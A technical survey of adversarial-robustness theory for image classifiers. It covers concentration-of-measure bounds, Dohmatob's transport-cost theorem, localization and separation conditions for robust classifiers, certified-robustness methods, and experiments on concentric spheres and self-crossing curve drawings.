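For uniformly random bits, Diochnos and colleagues had already found sharper numbers using Harper and Nigmatullin's isoperimetric inequality from the 1960s, which shows that Hamming balls expand most slowly among sets of the same size. One such ball is the set of all strings with at most k ones. The number of ones in a random string has mean n/2 and standard deviation √n/2, so a ball with 1% of the probability ends 2.33 standard deviations, or about 1.16√n ones, below the mean. Each flip changes the count by one, so a string with the mean number of ones is about 1.16√n flips from the ball.

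| Goal, starting from a risk of 1% | Flips needed for large n | Proven bound for every n |
|---|---|---|
| Reach an error from half of all strings | 1.17√n | 1.52√n |
| Reach an error from 99% of all strings | 2.34√n | 3.04√n |
| Reach an error from every string, on average | 1.17√n | 1.53√n |

Direct calculations for n = 1,000, 10,000 and 100,000 agree with the large-n column. So with 10,000 random bits, 234 flips achieve what could require up to 304 changes in the general case.

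### Dohmatob's theorem and the noise within a class

A dataset with well-separated classes is not concentrated as a whole. If half of the images show cats and half show lorries, a small expansion of the set of cat images may not reach any lorry images. *Limitations of Adversarial Robustness* (Dohmatob, 2018) avoids this problem by treating each class separately. Dohmatob called his result the "strong no free lunch" theorem because it extends a basic version that Tsipras and colleagues proved for one artificial problem.

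The theorem requires each class to satisfy a transport-cost inequality of Talagrand's. Picture the distribution μ of a class as a heap of sand, and let ν be any other heap with the same mass. The transport cost W₂(ν, μ) is the root-mean-square distance that the sand must travel under the cheapest plan for turning one heap into the other. The relative entropy KL(ν‖μ) measures how far the probabilities in ν differ from those in μ, regardless of distance. For some number σ and every ν, the class must satisfy

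W₂(ν, μ) ≤ σ · √( 2·KL(ν‖μ) )

In other words, a distribution statistically similar to μ must also be near it in space. Katalin Marton showed that this condition implies concentration.

1. Let r now be the classifier's error rate on the class, and let ν₁ be the class restricted to those errors. Its relative entropy is exactly ln(1/r), so its transport cost from μ is at most σ·√(2 ln(1/r)).
2. Let δ be the robust accuracy on the class, the share of its points that are further than ε from every error. Let ν₂ be the class restricted to these points. Its transport cost from μ is at most σ·√(2 ln(1/δ)).
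3. Turning ν₁ into ν₂ means moving every grain by more than ε. A detour through μ cannot cost less than the direct route, so ε is at most the sum of the two transport costs.

Write ε* for σ·√(2 ln(1/r)). For any budget ε above ε*, solving for δ gives

δ ≤ exp( −(ε − ε*)² / (2σ²) )

The threshold ε* is 3.0σ for an error rate of 1% and 5.3σ for one in a million. The logarithm changes slowly, so the threshold is essentially a few times σ. Dohmatob calls σ the natural noise level of the class. For a Gaussian class, it is the standard deviation in the direction in which the class varies most. At 2ε*, robust accuracy is at most the original error rate, so a classifier that was right on 99% of the class is right on at most 1% under attack.

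The errors in step 1 are inputs that the class itself can produce, so the attack ends at a member of the class that the classifier mislabels. The objection that a small change might have altered the true class therefore does not apply to the theorem.

Many standard distributions satisfy the condition, including those whose densities fall away from their peak at least as fast as a Gaussian's. Log-concavity alone is not enough, because the exponential distribution is log-concave but its tails are too heavy. The uniform distribution on a sphere of radius R in n dimensions also satisfies the condition, with σ close to R/√n, which recovers the bound of Gilmer and colleagues up to a constant. If a distribution satisfies the condition, so does its image under any map that stretches distances by at most a factor L, with σ multiplied by L. The percentile map from the Gaussian to the cube has L = 0.40,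 so the uniform distribution on the cube satisfies the condition, as do the output distributions of image generators with limited stretching.

Dohmatob also states a version for ℓ∞ in which the threshold is smaller by a factor of √n. This version is false in general, though the ℓ2 theorem is unaffected. The slowest-growing set that Prescott and colleagues found for ℓ∞, a threshold on one coordinate, is a counterexample. For a Gaussian class with σ = 1 in 3,072 dimensions and an error rate of 1%, a budget of 0.11 per coordinate should, by the formula, reduce robust accuracy to 1% or less, but robust accuracy remains 98.7%.

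The paper's only test on real data used MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits. Dohmatob trained a network to 98% accuracy and then attacked it with increasing ℓ∞ budgets. Accuracy fell slowly at first and then steeply, which he read as a sign that the data may be concentrated. This is weak evidence, because accuracy would fall similarly on any data where most images are at a similar distance from an error. Dohmatob asked for more extensive experiments.

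### When the theorems do not apply

All of these budgets contain ln(1/r), which is infinite when r = 0, so the theorems don't cover a classifier that never errs. The cube theorems of Shafahi and colleagues do, because they start from labels rather than errors. The exception is narrow, since an error rate of one in 10¹⁰⁰, which no test set can distinguish from zero, would still put Dohmatob's threshold at only 21.5σ.

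The more serious gap is the concentration rate of the actual data. Diochnos and colleagues say that neither their results nor the other bounds known at the time cover the distributions that produce images or voices. Even if a class satisfies Dohmatob's condition for some σ, the resulting threshold may be too large to explain imperceptible attacks, because σ must be at least as large as the standard deviation in every direction. Suppose that the average brightness of the images in a CIFAR-10 class has a standard deviation of 0.1, on a scale from 0 to 1. Along the direction that brightens every pixel value equally, this is an ℓ2 standard deviation of 5.5. The threshold for an error rate of 1% would then be at least 16.8, nearly ten times the ℓ2 length of a shift of 8/255 in every value.

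### Finding the nearby error

In some settings, an attacker can find a nearby error quickly, so a defender cannot rely on the search being too hard in the way that cryptography relies on problems nobody can solve quickly. *Can Adversarially Robust Learning Leverage Computational Hardness?* (Mahloujifar and Mahmoody, 2018) showed this for classifiers that have a constant error rate and take lists of n independent entries as input. The attack changes about √n entries and runs in polynomial time, meaning its running time grows no faster than a fixed power of n. *Computational Concentration of Measure* (Etesami, Mahloujifar and Mahmoody, 2019) extended the result to much smaller error rates and matched the best possible distance up to a constant factor.

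Their attack goes through the list from left to right. At each entry, the attacker estimates the chance that the list will end up in the error region if all later entries are random, by filling in those entries at random many times and counting how often the classifier is wrong. If the best available value for the current entry would multiply this chance by at least e^λ, where λ is a small constant chosen in advance, the attacker switches to it. The attacker also switches if keeping the current value would divide the chance by e^λ or more. Otherwise the entry stays the same.

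The earlier attack tested for a fixed increase in the chance, of about 1/√n, rather than an increase by a fixed factor. That fails for small error rates, because a chance already below 1/√n can drop to zero without triggering a switch. With a fixed factor, the chance never reaches zero and must end at 1.

Etesami and colleagues count the switches by following the logarithm of the chance, which has to rise from ln r to 0. In their accounting, each switch contributes at least λ, while the entries left alone lose at most λ²/2 each on average. If T is the expected number of switches, then

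λT − nλ²/2 ≤ ln(1/r)

and the best choice of λ gives T ≤ √(2n·ln(1/r)). For the record with 10,000 entries and a classifier with 1% error, this is about 304 changes on average, twice the bound of 152 on the distance to the nearest error. The calculation assumes exact knowledge of the chances. With estimates, the attacker gives up if the chance becomes too small to measure, and Etesami and colleagues prove that this rarely happens.

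The attacker has to examine inputs far from the original, even though the final change is small. Suppose the errors are the bit strings with fewer ones than average. A typical string outside this set has about √n ones too many, so the attacker can reach an error by changing about that many ones to zeros. If the attacker flips m bits at random instead, the number of ones changes by only about √m, so nearly all n bits would have to flip. Etesami and colleagues proved that any attack that examines only nearby inputs, or that chooses all its queries in advance, can need exponentially many queries.

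These attacks need samples from the data distribution and a way to check whether the classifier is wrong on any chosen input. For photographs, someone would have to supply true labels for a huge number of artificial images. The entries of each input must also be independent, which pixel values are not. Etesami and colleagues obtained a similar result for Gaussian data under ℓ1 distance, the sum of the absolute changes, but say that their attacks do not rule out robust classifiers for images or voice.

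### Training data and quantum states

Mahloujifar and colleagues also applied concentration to data poisoning, in which an attacker alters the training data. The argument assumes that training examples are independent of one another, which is far more plausible than assuming that pixels are. The "error region" is now the set of training sets that lead to some bad outcome, such as a classifier that mislabels one particular image. If 1% of training sets of 50,000 examples lead to this outcome, an attacker can produce it from 99% of all training sets of that size by replacing at most 679 examples, or 1.4%. The replacements all have correct labels, so checking labels would not expose the attack. Mahloujifar and Mahmoody gave a polynomial-time version that chooses each replacement without seeing later examples, and Etesami and colleagues extended it to rarer outcomes.

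Quantum classifiers take quantum states as inputs, and a state of q qubits has dimension d = 2^q. Liu and Wittek (2019), in *Vulnerability of quantum classification to adversarial perturbations*, considered states that a random unitary transformation produces from a fixed starting state. These transformations form a normal Lévy family. If a classifier has risk r and its adversarial risk is to stay below R, the perturbation ε must satisfy

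ε² < (4/d) · ln( 2 / (r(1 − R)) )

This formula contains the same misprinted square root, so the constant may be too small by a factor of up to two, but the tolerable ε² still halves with every added qubit. Liu and Wittek calculate that the number of copies of the state needed to check for such small changes grows at least as fast as d⁴, which could cancel a quantum computer's speed advantage. Their result assumes states spread over the whole space. *Robust in Practice* (2020) objects that realistic tasks, such as classifying ordinary images encoded as quantum states, use only a subset of that space, and that the result does not show whether the same vulnerability exists there.

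## Theorems on when robust classifiers exist

The theorems so far give conditions under which a robust classifier is impossible. *Adversarial Examples Might be Avoidable* (Pal, Sulam and Vidal, 2023) shows that if a robust classifier does exist, at least one class must lie almost entirely in a tiny part of the space. Conversely, a robust classifier exists if the data are concentrated in this way and the classes are also far enough apart.

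The property behind this result is localization. A class with distribution q in n dimensions is localized, with parameters C, ε and δ, if some set S satisfies

q(S) ≥ 1 − δ and vol(S) ≤ C · exp(−nε)

Photographs plausibly have this property, since picking pixel values at random would almost never produce one. Pal and colleagues first called the property "concentration", but Pal, Vidal and Sulam (2024) renamed it in a sequel, *Certified Robustness against Sparse Adversarial Perturbations via Data Localization*, to avoid confusion with concentration of measure.

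### Why a robust class must be small

The 2023 theorem uses ℓ2 distance and the corrupted-instance definition. All data lie inside a ball B of radius 1, far enough from its surface that no allowed perturbation leaves the ball. Suppose a classifier has adversarial risk at most δ at budget ε.

1. Adversarial risk is an average over the classes, so in at least one class k the share of vulnerable points is at most δ.
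2. Let A be the region that the classifier labels k. A point of class k is safe only if every point within ε of it is also in A. These safe points form the core of A, which therefore holds at least 1 − δ of the class.
3. Adding a ball of radius ε around every point of the core gives a set that still fits inside A. The Brunn–Minkowski inequality, a classical result on the volumes of sums of sets, then gives vol(A)^(1/n) ≥ vol(core)^(1/n) + ε · vol(B)^(1/n).
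4. Since A lies inside B, vol(B) is at least vol(A). Hence vol(core) ≤ (1 − ε)ⁿ · vol(A) ≤ exp(−nε) · vol(A).

The last step relies on the fact that nearly all the volume of a high-dimensional body is close to its surface. Shrinking a ball's radius by 1% leaves 97% of its volume in three dimensions, but only 4 parts in 10¹⁴ in 3,072 dimensions.

However, the exponential factor follows from the assumption that no perturbation of size ε can move a data point outside the unit ball. Under this assumption, all the data lie in a ball of radius 1 − ε, which has (1 − ε)ⁿ times the volume of the unit ball. The data are therefore localized whether or not a robust classifier exists. The existence of a robust classifier only improves the constant C, from the volume of the unit ball to the volume of A.

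Without the assumption, the conclusion can fail. For example, one class could fill the part of the image cube where the first pixel value is below 0.4, and another the part where it is above 0.6. A classifier that thresholds this pixel at 0.5 withstands every ℓ2 change smaller than 0.1, yet each class fills 40% of the cube in any dimension. A weaker condition does hold on the cube, and it follows from the ℓ2 theorem of Shafahi and colleagues. If a classifier gives a label to at most half of the cube, the points with that label that are safe at budget ε fill at most exp(−πε²)/(2πε) of the cube. For the CIFAR-10 budget of 1.74, this is about one part in 146,000.

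### Separation between the classes

Small volume alone does not guarantee that a robust classifier exists, because two classes might occupy the same small set. Pal and colleagues therefore add a second condition, that each class k has a set S_k containing at least 1 − δ of its probability mass, and that at most a share γ of the class lies within 2ε of the other classes' sets. Under this condition, there is a classifier with an adversarial risk of at most δ + γ.

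The classifier labels an input k if it is within ε of S_k and of no other class's set, and labels all remaining inputs arbitrarily. If a point in S_k is more than 2ε from the other sets, a change of at most ε leaves it within ε of S_k and more than ε from the others, so its label is still k. Robustness can fail only at the class's other points, which make up at most δ + γ of the class.

This proof does not use volume. Separation is also necessary. If two points of different classes are at most 2ε apart, the point halfway between them is within ε of both, and a classifier can give it only one label. The safe points of different classes must therefore be more than 2ε apart. So under ℓ2 distance, the existence of a robust classifier is equivalent to separation, up to a factor in the error that depends on the number of classes.

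The halfway argument also shows that no construction can reduce the required separation from 2ε to ε, which Pal and colleagues suggested might be possible. If each of two classes consists of a single point and the points are 1.5ε apart, the weaker condition holds perfectly, but no classifier can be robust at both points.

A robust classifier can exist even when the classes overlap somewhat. In one of their examples, the classes are two thin slabs that cross at right angles inside the cube from −1 to 1. Points near the crossing are vulnerable, but they are few enough that the adversarial risk is at most 2ε plus half the thickness of a slab, whatever the dimension. With very thin slabs and ε = 0.1, this bound is about 20%.

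Pal and colleagues argue that separation is plausible for photographs because a small change does not turn a dog into a cat. They add that the sets may be too complicated to compute. Even on simple separated data, ordinary training may not find the robust classifier. *Can Implicit Bias Imply Adversarial Robustness?* (Min and Vidal, 2024) describes such a result by Frei and colleagues (2023). When the data form clusters with little correlation between them, gradient flow (an idealised form of the usual training method) arrives at an accurate network that small attacks can fool, even though a much more robust two-layer network exists. Min and Vidal proved that the same training gives a robust network if the network uses a polynomial version of the usual activation function.

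### A classifier for data near several subspaces

To build an actual classifier, Pal and colleagues assumed that each class lies close to its own low-dimensional flat subspace, and that these subspaces all pass through a common point. Computer vision researchers have long used this model, for example to group photographs of faces taken under changing light.

The classifier rebuilds an input x from a few training images s₁, s₂, … and takes a vote among them. To choose the images, it finds the vector d that maximises

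x·d − |d|²/(2λ), subject to |sᵢ·d| ≤ 1 for every training image

where λ is a fixed positive number. The training images for which sᵢ·d reaches 1 or −1 are called active, and the most common label among them is the output.

The certificate comes from the geometry of this problem. The constraints define a polytope, a many-sided solid with flat faces, and d is its nearest point to λx. If λx′ equals a point on the face containing d plus a combination of the active images (or their negatives) with non-negative weights, the nearest point to λx′ is also on that face and the label cannot change. The inputs x′ that meet this condition form a polyhedron that extends without limit in some directions, so the guarantee covers changes of any size in those directions.

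Pal and colleagues tested the method on MNIST digits scaled to length 1, using 10,000 training images, and it was right about 97% of the time. They compared it with randomized smoothing, which classifies many noisy copies of an image and takes a majority vote. If the noise has standard deviation σ and the winning label gets a share p of the votes, no ℓ2 change smaller than σ·Φ⁻¹(p) can alter the result. Smoothing's certified accuracy fell below 10%, the level of guessing, at about ε = 0.06. When they attacked the smoothed network with changes confined to the new method's polyhedra, the network's accuracy fell below 10% by about ε = 0.4, while the new classifier kept its accuracy.

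That last result is true by construction, because the attack searched only where the new classifier's output cannot change. An unrestricted attack did find changes that fooled it. The comparison also puts smoothing at a disadvantage, because estimating p from 100 noisy copies per image limits the certificate to at most 1.5σ, however good the network is. Still, the experiment shows that a certificate can cover large changes that a ball around the image leaves out, on data simple enough for the subspace model.

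### Extensions since 2024

The 2024 sequel covers an attacker who changes a few pixel values by any amount. Pal and colleagues proved that separation is sufficient for any distance, including ℓ0. For the necessary condition, they replaced Brunn–Minkowski with Talagrand's inequality, which holds without assumptions about the boundary of the cube. If a robust classifier exists, at least 1 − δ of some class lies in a set of volume at most C · exp(−ε²/n). C is slightly more than 1 if the classifier assigns that class a small share of the cube. For an MNIST image, which has 784 pixel values, and a budget of 13 changes, the exponential factor is 0.81, so the condition excludes very little.

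Their classifier for this attack, Box-NN, covers each class with boxes, where a box specifies a range for every pixel value. The distance from an image to a box is the number of values outside their ranges. Changing one value alters each distance by at most 1, so the label cannot change if the number of changed values is less than half the difference between the image's distance to the nearest box and its distance to the nearest box of another class. On MNIST, Box-NN could guarantee at least 50% accuracy against 13 changed values, compared with 12 for the best earlier method. On Fashion-MNIST, which contains small pictures of clothing, the figure was 22, compared with 16 for the one earlier method tested. They found suitable boxes hard to learn for more complicated images.

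In *Certified Robustness from Approximate Gaussian Mixture Structures in Pretrained Latent Spaces*, Emmanouilidis, Ding and colleagues (2026) object that nobody can check the earlier conditions on real data, because the theorems do not specify the sets S_k. If every class is Gaussian, the sets can be ellipsoids, and formulas give their volume and overlap. Photographs are not Gaussian, so Emmanouilidis and colleagues first convert each image into a list of features with a pretrained network, which they tune to make the features of each class roughly Gaussian.

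| CIFAR-10, ℓ2 budget | Certified accuracy reported by Emmanouilidis and colleagues | Best earlier method in their comparison |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 84.5% | 81.0% |
| 0.5 | 78.2% | 60.2% |
| 1.0 | 40.5% | 39.5% |

On ImageNet at a budget of 1.0, the method reached a certified accuracy of 45.7%, against 67.0% for a method based on image generators that took 13 times as long. The guarantee is weaker than "certified" suggests, because it needs an upper limit on how much the network stretches distances near each image. Emmanouilidis and colleagues only estimate this limit, so their value may be too low. The guaranteed accuracy also falls by √(KL/2), where KL is the relative entropy between the actual features and the Gaussian model. A relative entropy of 0.02 lowers the guaranteed accuracy by ten percentage points, and a relative entropy of 2 reduces it to zero.

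### Localized data can still be concentrated

The theorems that start from labels do not apply when a class is localized strongly enough, because localization raises the class's peak density. Pal and colleagues illustrate this on the sphere with a class concentrated so tightly around one pole that its density there is infinite. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues point out that this removes the assumption behind an impossibility result but does not guarantee robustness. In the sphere example, the class extends to a distance of 0.1 from the pole and the other class begins at that distance, so a change of 0.05 can move half of the first class across the boundary.

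The theorems that start from errors do not depend on density or volume. The two concentric spheres of Gilmer and colleagues are an example. A sphere's surface has zero volume, so both classes are as localized as possible. The spheres are 0.3 apart, so the classifier built from separated sets withstands every change smaller than 0.15. This classifier makes no errors, so it does not contradict the theorems. Any classifier that errs on a fixed share of the inner sphere has errors near most of that sphere's points. To keep adversarial risk at or below 1% at a budget of 0.1, a classifier needs an ordinary risk on that sphere below a few in a million at n = 500, and below roughly 10⁻¹⁵ at n = 3,072.

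Localization compares a class with the space around it and requires only one small set, while concentration describes how every large set expands within the data, regardless of the surrounding space. Pal and colleagues illustrate the difference with data spread evenly over a cube with sides of length a. Reducing a from 1 to ½ makes the data far more localized but leaves the concentration function under ℓ0 distance unchanged, since ℓ0 ignores the size of a change. Under ℓ2, the same reduction halves every distance, so an attacker needs only half the budget to reach an error even though the data is more localized.

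All four combinations of the two properties occur:

| Data spread evenly over | Distance | Localized? | Concentrated, relative to its own size? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The whole cube | ℓ2 | no | yes |
| The whole cube | ℓ∞ | no | no |
| A cube with sides of ½ | ℓ2 | yes | yes |
| The surface of a sphere | ℓ2 | yes | yes |
| Uniformly grey images, from black to white | ℓ2 | yes | no |

The error-based bound is essentially exact on the sphere, though Pal and colleagues consider the error-based theorems loose because people misread some handwritten digits and are still robust to small changes. If people do make errors at a noticeable rate and remain robust, the more likely explanation is that images are less concentrated than a sphere, or that some of the "errors" are ambiguous digits with no single correct label.

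### The remaining ways out

A classifier that always answers can be robust only if neither family of theorems rules it out. The label-based bounds do not rule it out when the classes are separated and compact. There are three possible ways to avoid the error-based bounds.

1. The classifier makes no errors on the data.
2. It makes extremely few errors. Suppose that two Gaussian classes have standard deviation σ and means 10σ apart, with the boundary halfway between them. The risk is about 3 in ten million, and at a budget of 2σ the adversarial risk is still only 0.13%. On a sphere with a fixed budget, the permissible risk shrinks exponentially with the dimension, and a test set of 10,000 images cannot confirm such low rates.
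3. The data are not concentrated at the attacker's budget, in the norm that the attacker uses. If a classifier is wrong on the darkest 1% of uniformly grey images, a shift of 8/255 in every pixel value raises its adversarial risk only to about 4%.

Results on MNIST give some support to the third possibility. Gilmer and colleagues constructed an artificial error region, a half-space whose boundary is perpendicular to a direction in which the digits vary most. This region contains 1% of the images, and the average image is 6.6 away from it in ℓ2 distance. An ordinary network they trained had a slightly lower error rate, 0.7%, but its nearest errors were only 1.3 away on average. The geometry of the digits thus allows errors to be about five times as far away as that network's were, although no one had trained a classifier whose errors formed the artificial region.

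## Experiments on synthetic data with a known distribution

Nobody can write down the distribution that photographs come from, so an experimenter cannot be certain whether a classifier's error region is empty, or whether an altered photograph could still have come from that distribution. Synthetic data with a known distribution remove both doubts. *In-distribution adversarial attacks on object recognition models using gradient-free search* (2021) adds a practical reason to use synthetic data: testing a classifier on one region of a distribution requires fresh samples from that region, which a collection of internet photographs cannot supply.

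### Errors on the concentric spheres

Gilmer and colleagues did most of their experiments on the concentric spheres, of radius 1 and 1.3, in 500 dimensions. They trained a network with two hidden layers of 1,000 units each, using the ReLU activation function, which replaces negative values with zero. Training took a million steps with 50 new points each, so the network saw 50 million different points. It then made no errors on 10 million new points from each sphere.

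They also designed an attack that never leaves the data:

1. Start from a random point on one of the spheres.
2. Take a small step in the direction that most increases the network's loss, the measure of how badly it does on the true label.
3. Rescale the new point to its original length, which puts it back on the same sphere.
4. Repeat up to 1,000 times, and stop at the first point that the network gets wrong.

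The true label depends only on a point's distance from the origin, so it stays the same throughout the attack. Any error the attack finds is therefore a mistake on a genuine member of the class.

The attack found errors at an average distance of 0.18 from random starting points on the inner sphere. For comparison, the closest two among 10,000 random points on that sphere were 1.25 apart. Gilmer and colleagues also looked at flat slices through the centre. The network's boundary on a random slice was close to the ideal circle between the two spheres, but on a slice through two of the worst errors, the network mislabelled the entire circle where the slice met the outer sphere. Such circles take up so little of a 500-dimensional sphere that none of 10 million random points had landed on one.

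The sphere theorem explains most, but not quite all, of how close the errors are. If the errors formed a cap at an average distance of 0.18, they would make up about 3 points in 100,000, and a test on 10 million points from the inner sphere would have found about 300 of them. The network's errors were far rarer than that, and errors that rare could have been 0.22 or more away on average.

Gilmer and colleagues repeated the training in 10 to 100 dimensions, in steps of 10. Below 100 dimensions, the attack eventually found no errors from any of 100 starting points. At 100 dimensions, the average distance to an error settled at about 0.7. If that measurement is accurate, the theorem implies an error rate of at most about one in a trillion, so the networks in lower dimensions may have had no errors, or errors too rare and too distant for the attack to find. In higher dimensions, the same amount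 of training leaves a less exact boundary, and errors of a given probability lie closer to all other points. The experiment does not separate these two effects.

### An ellipsoid in place of a sphere

A search can find errors in a ReLU network but cannot prove that there are none. Gilmer and colleagues therefore trained a second network that allows an exact check. It has one hidden layer of 1,000 units, each of which squares its input. After a rotation of the coordinates, its rule is to answer "outer sphere" whenever

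α₁z₁² + α₂z₂² + … + α₅₀₀z₅₀₀² > 1

where z is the rotated input and the coefficients αᵢ come from the learned weights. The boundary is an ellipsoid that extends 1/√αᵢ from the centre along axis i. It separates the spheres perfectly if this length is between 1 and 1.3 on every axis, which means that every αᵢ is between 0.59 and 1. To find out whether the network has any errors on the data, one only has to read off 500 numbers.

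With the same 50 million training points as before, all 500 coefficients were in the correct range. With one million training points, the network again made no errors on 20 million test points, but most of its coefficients were wrong. The paper's text gives 325 wrong coefficients out of 500 and an estimated error rate of 10⁻²⁰ for this result, but a figure caption gives 394 and 10⁻¹¹. These numbers may come from different training runs, though the paper does not say so.

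The error rates are estimates because they are far too small to measure. Write a random point on the inner sphere as a vector of standard Gaussian numbers uᵢ divided by its length. The network misclassifies the point when the sum of (αᵢ − 1)uᵢ² is positive. This sum has 500 independent terms, so it roughly follows a bell curve with mean m and standard deviation s, where

m = Σ(αᵢ − 1), s² = 2·Σ(αᵢ − 1)², error rate ≈ Φ(m/s)

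(The version in the paper's main text has a wrong sign and lacks a square root, but the appendix derives it correctly.)

Suppose that half of the coefficients are 1.2 and the other half are 0.4, so that every one of them is wrong. Then m = −100 and s is about 14, so the estimated error rate is below one in a trillion, and the same holds for the outer sphere. The mistakes cancel because a typical point has about half of its squared length in each group of coordinates. To reach an error on the inner sphere, an attacker has to raise the first group's share of the squared length from one half to three quarters, which takes a rotation of 15 degrees, or a distance of 0.26. A network can therefore be wrong along every axis and pass any feasible test, yet still have an error fairly close to almost every point.

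Ordinary training does not remove such mistakes and can introduce them. Gilmer and colleagues trained the quadratic network starting from a perfect solution. The average loss on test points fell, but the worst loss on the spheres rose steeply, and after 1,000 steps the attack could find errors. Training minimises the average loss, which keeps falling as the network becomes more confident about typical points, even if the boundary no longer lies between the spheres along some axes.

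### Sixty networks near the limit

To compare trained networks with the theoretical limit, Gilmer and colleagues trained 60 of them in 500 dimensions. They used three architectures: the ReLU network above, the quadratic network, and a much larger ReLU network with eight layers and 29 million parameters. They trained each architecture on five sizes of training set, from 1,000 points to an unlimited supply, with four random starts for each size. Several times during training, they used a million random points to estimate the error rate on the inner sphere and 100 attacks to estimate the average distance to an error.

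In every case, the measured distance was close to the largest that any classifier with that error rate could achieve. A few networks seemed to exceed this limit, which Gilmer and colleagues attributed to noise in the measurements and to attacks that missed the nearest error. The network with 29 million parameters was no further from the limit than the quadratic network, which has about 500,000.

On the spheres, the errors of networks with very different designs were all about as far from the data as the networks' error rates allowed. This is good evidence against the idea that a flaw in deep networks scatters errors among the data, but it covers only error rates high enough to measure with a million points. Networks trained on at least 10,000 points eventually became too accurate for the comparison. They include the first ReLU network, which had errors closer to the data than its error rate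 required.

### Classifiers that solve the task

The limit does not apply to a classifier that makes no errors, and such classifiers are not hard to find for the spheres. In *Bayesian Adversarial Spheres*, Bekasov and Murray (2018) applied logistic regression, one of the simplest classifiers, to the squares of the 500 coordinates. With a large training set, the classifier became immune to attack. With 1,000 training points, its validation error rate was still below 10⁻⁵, but Bekasov and Murray could find points that it mislabelled with more than 99% confidence. Penalizing large weights, the usual remedy for overfitting, did not help.

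They then averaged the predictions of 1,000 different boundaries that all fitted the training points. The highest confidence in a wrong label that the attack could reach fell to 56%. When they also assumed that the 500 weights are probably similar, it fell to 34%, which is too low for a mistake. The 1,000 training points were therefore enough to prevent mistakes under this attack when the model included some information about the problem's symmetry.

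Garg, Sharan and colleagues (2018), in *A Spectral View of Adversarially Robust Features*, proved that a more general method also works. It uses only the distances between points:

1. Take a sample of training points from both spheres, add the point to be classified, and link any two points that are closer than a threshold slightly above √2.
2. In high dimensions, two random points on the inner sphere are about 1.41 apart, so nearly all of them are linked. Two points on the outer sphere are about 1.84 apart, and points on different spheres about 1.64, so the outer points stay isolated.
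3. Compute features of each point from the eigenvectors of a matrix that describes the links. All inner points get the same features, and all outer points get another set.
4. Train any simple classifier on these features.

An attacker can move a point by up to an eighth of the gap between the spheres, or 0.0375 here, without changing which points it is linked to. The method fails only on a share of points that shrinks exponentially with the dimension, so it does not contradict the sphere theorem. At these distances, the closest training point to a point on the outer sphere is usually on the inner one, so a nearest-neighbour classifier does badly.

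Garg and colleagues list heavy computation among the method's drawbacks. Their tests on handwritten digits used only attacks designed against a different network, and they warn that stronger attacks might do more damage. *Constructing a provably adversarially-robust classifier from a high accuracy one* (2019) instead converts an accurate classifier into a provably robust one. On the spheres, the guaranteed budget is below the optimum, and the guarantee may be poor if the target for adversarial risk is far above the original error rate.

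Some failures on the spheres come from network design. In 2019, Vaishnavh Nagarajan and Zico Kolter moved a network's training points straight outwards or inwards onto the other sphere and found that it mislabelled all of them. Bachmann, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Hofmann (2021), in *Uniform Convergence, Adversarial Spheres and a Simple Remedy*, traced this to the bias, a constant that a network adds to its output. Without biases, doubling the input of a ReLU network doubles its output, so the label cannot change along a line outwards from the centre. They proved for infinitely wide networks that the failure disappears once the training set or the output bias is large enough. With spheres of radius 1 and 1.11 in 100 dimensions, it disappeared at the predicted sample sizes. They say the failure arises because distance from the centre alone determines the label, so it does not carry over directly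 to other datasets.

Someone who knows that only the input's length matters can solve the spheres problem immediately. *From Approximation to Emergence* describes harder tasks, on which an accurate classifier is easy to learn and enough data would in principle identify a robust one, but no efficient algorithm that relies on averages over the data can find it.

### Curves that cross themselves

The attack on the spheres searched for errors only among possible data points. An attacker who changes pixels can also produce inputs outside the data distribution, and *Mathematical theory of deep learning* (2024) points out that even a classifier that is right on all possible data can have adversarial examples if the data do not fill the input space. Measuring how common these are in a visual task requires images for which you can tell whether a changed version still belongs to the data distribution.

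Kindermans and Staats (2022), in *When adversarial examples are excusable*, built such a task from drawings of curves. The classifier must decide whether a curve crosses itself. A generator turns a latent vector of 1,200 random numbers into a curve and draws it as a grey image of 60 by 60 pixels. A separate program computes the true label from the curve. The data manifold is the set of images the generator can produce.

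A standard image network was trained on 66 million drawings without repeating any, about 55 times as many images as ImageNet's training set contains. One attack on the trained network changed the pixels directly. The other changed the latent vector, redrew the curve and recomputed its true label, so the altered drawing stayed on the data manifold.

| Training | Attack | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | None | 98.75% |
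| Ordinary | Latent vector, at the most damaging of nine sizes | 94.8% |
| Ordinary | Pixels, ℓ2 budget 0.15 (very hard to see) | 12.86% |
| With random noise added to the images | Pixels, ℓ2 budget 0.15 | 92.84% |

Restricting the attack to the data manifold removed more than 90% of the errors. The two budgets are not comparable, because one measures changes to pixels and the other changes to latent numbers. However, Kindermans and Staats tried latent changes from 0.01875 to 4.8, and none lowered accuracy below the 94.8% in the table. The errors that remained tended to be near the true boundary between the classes. Of the drawings that the network misclassified without an attack, 53% were within a latent distance of 0.01875 of a drawing with the other true label, compared with 6% of all drawings. Errors from the latent attack were also closer to the true boundary than typical drawings, while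 errors from the pixel attack were not.

The concentration argument, which starts from errors on the data, explains little of the damage here. The latent vector consists of 900 standard Gaussian numbers and 300 angles spread evenly over a full circle, so the Gaussian inequality applies if we allow for distances being stretched by up to a factor of 2.5. For an error rate of 1.25%, the inequality guarantees only that at least 1.35% of drawings are within a latent distance of 0.075 of an error. The distance must reach 5.6 before the guarantee covers half of the drawings.

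The same calculation shows that the latent attack must have missed most of the errors at a latent distance of 4.8. At least 37% of drawings must have an error within that distance, but the attack never brought the total error rate above 5.2%. These missed errors do not support the concentration argument, because large latent changes visibly redraw the curve and often change its true label. At the small distances that matter for adversarial examples, the inequality requires hardly any errors beyond those the network already makes, and the attack found few.

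Nearly all of the successful pixel attacks therefore created images outside the data manifold. The network's 1.25% test error does not measure errors on these images, because the generator cannot produce them. The result for training with noise fits this explanation, because noise spreads the training images over a region that contains the attacked images. This result is less direct evidence, since training with noise could also smooth the network in other ways.

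### From known distributions to photographs

Experiments on known distributions are useful for refuting general claims. The spheres experiment is a counterexample to the claim that adversarial examples always lie outside the data distribution, and the curves experiment is one to the claim that test error always accounts for them. Neither experiment can show whether photographs are more like the spheres or the curves.

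There are reasons to doubt that photographs behave like the spheres. Kindermans and Staats note that no change to a point in 500 dimensions counts as imperceptible, since the point is not a picture of anything. The spheres also spread equally in all directions, whereas Gilmer and colleagues found that about 100 of the 784 directions account for most of the variation among MNIST digits. On the digits, the distance to an error did not depend on error rate alone. The errors of Gilmer and colleagues' ordinary network were 1.3 away on average. A network that another group had trained on adversarial examples erred twice as often, on 1.4% of images, but its errors were an estimated 5.0 away. Gilmer and colleagues expected the true distance to be somewhat smaller.

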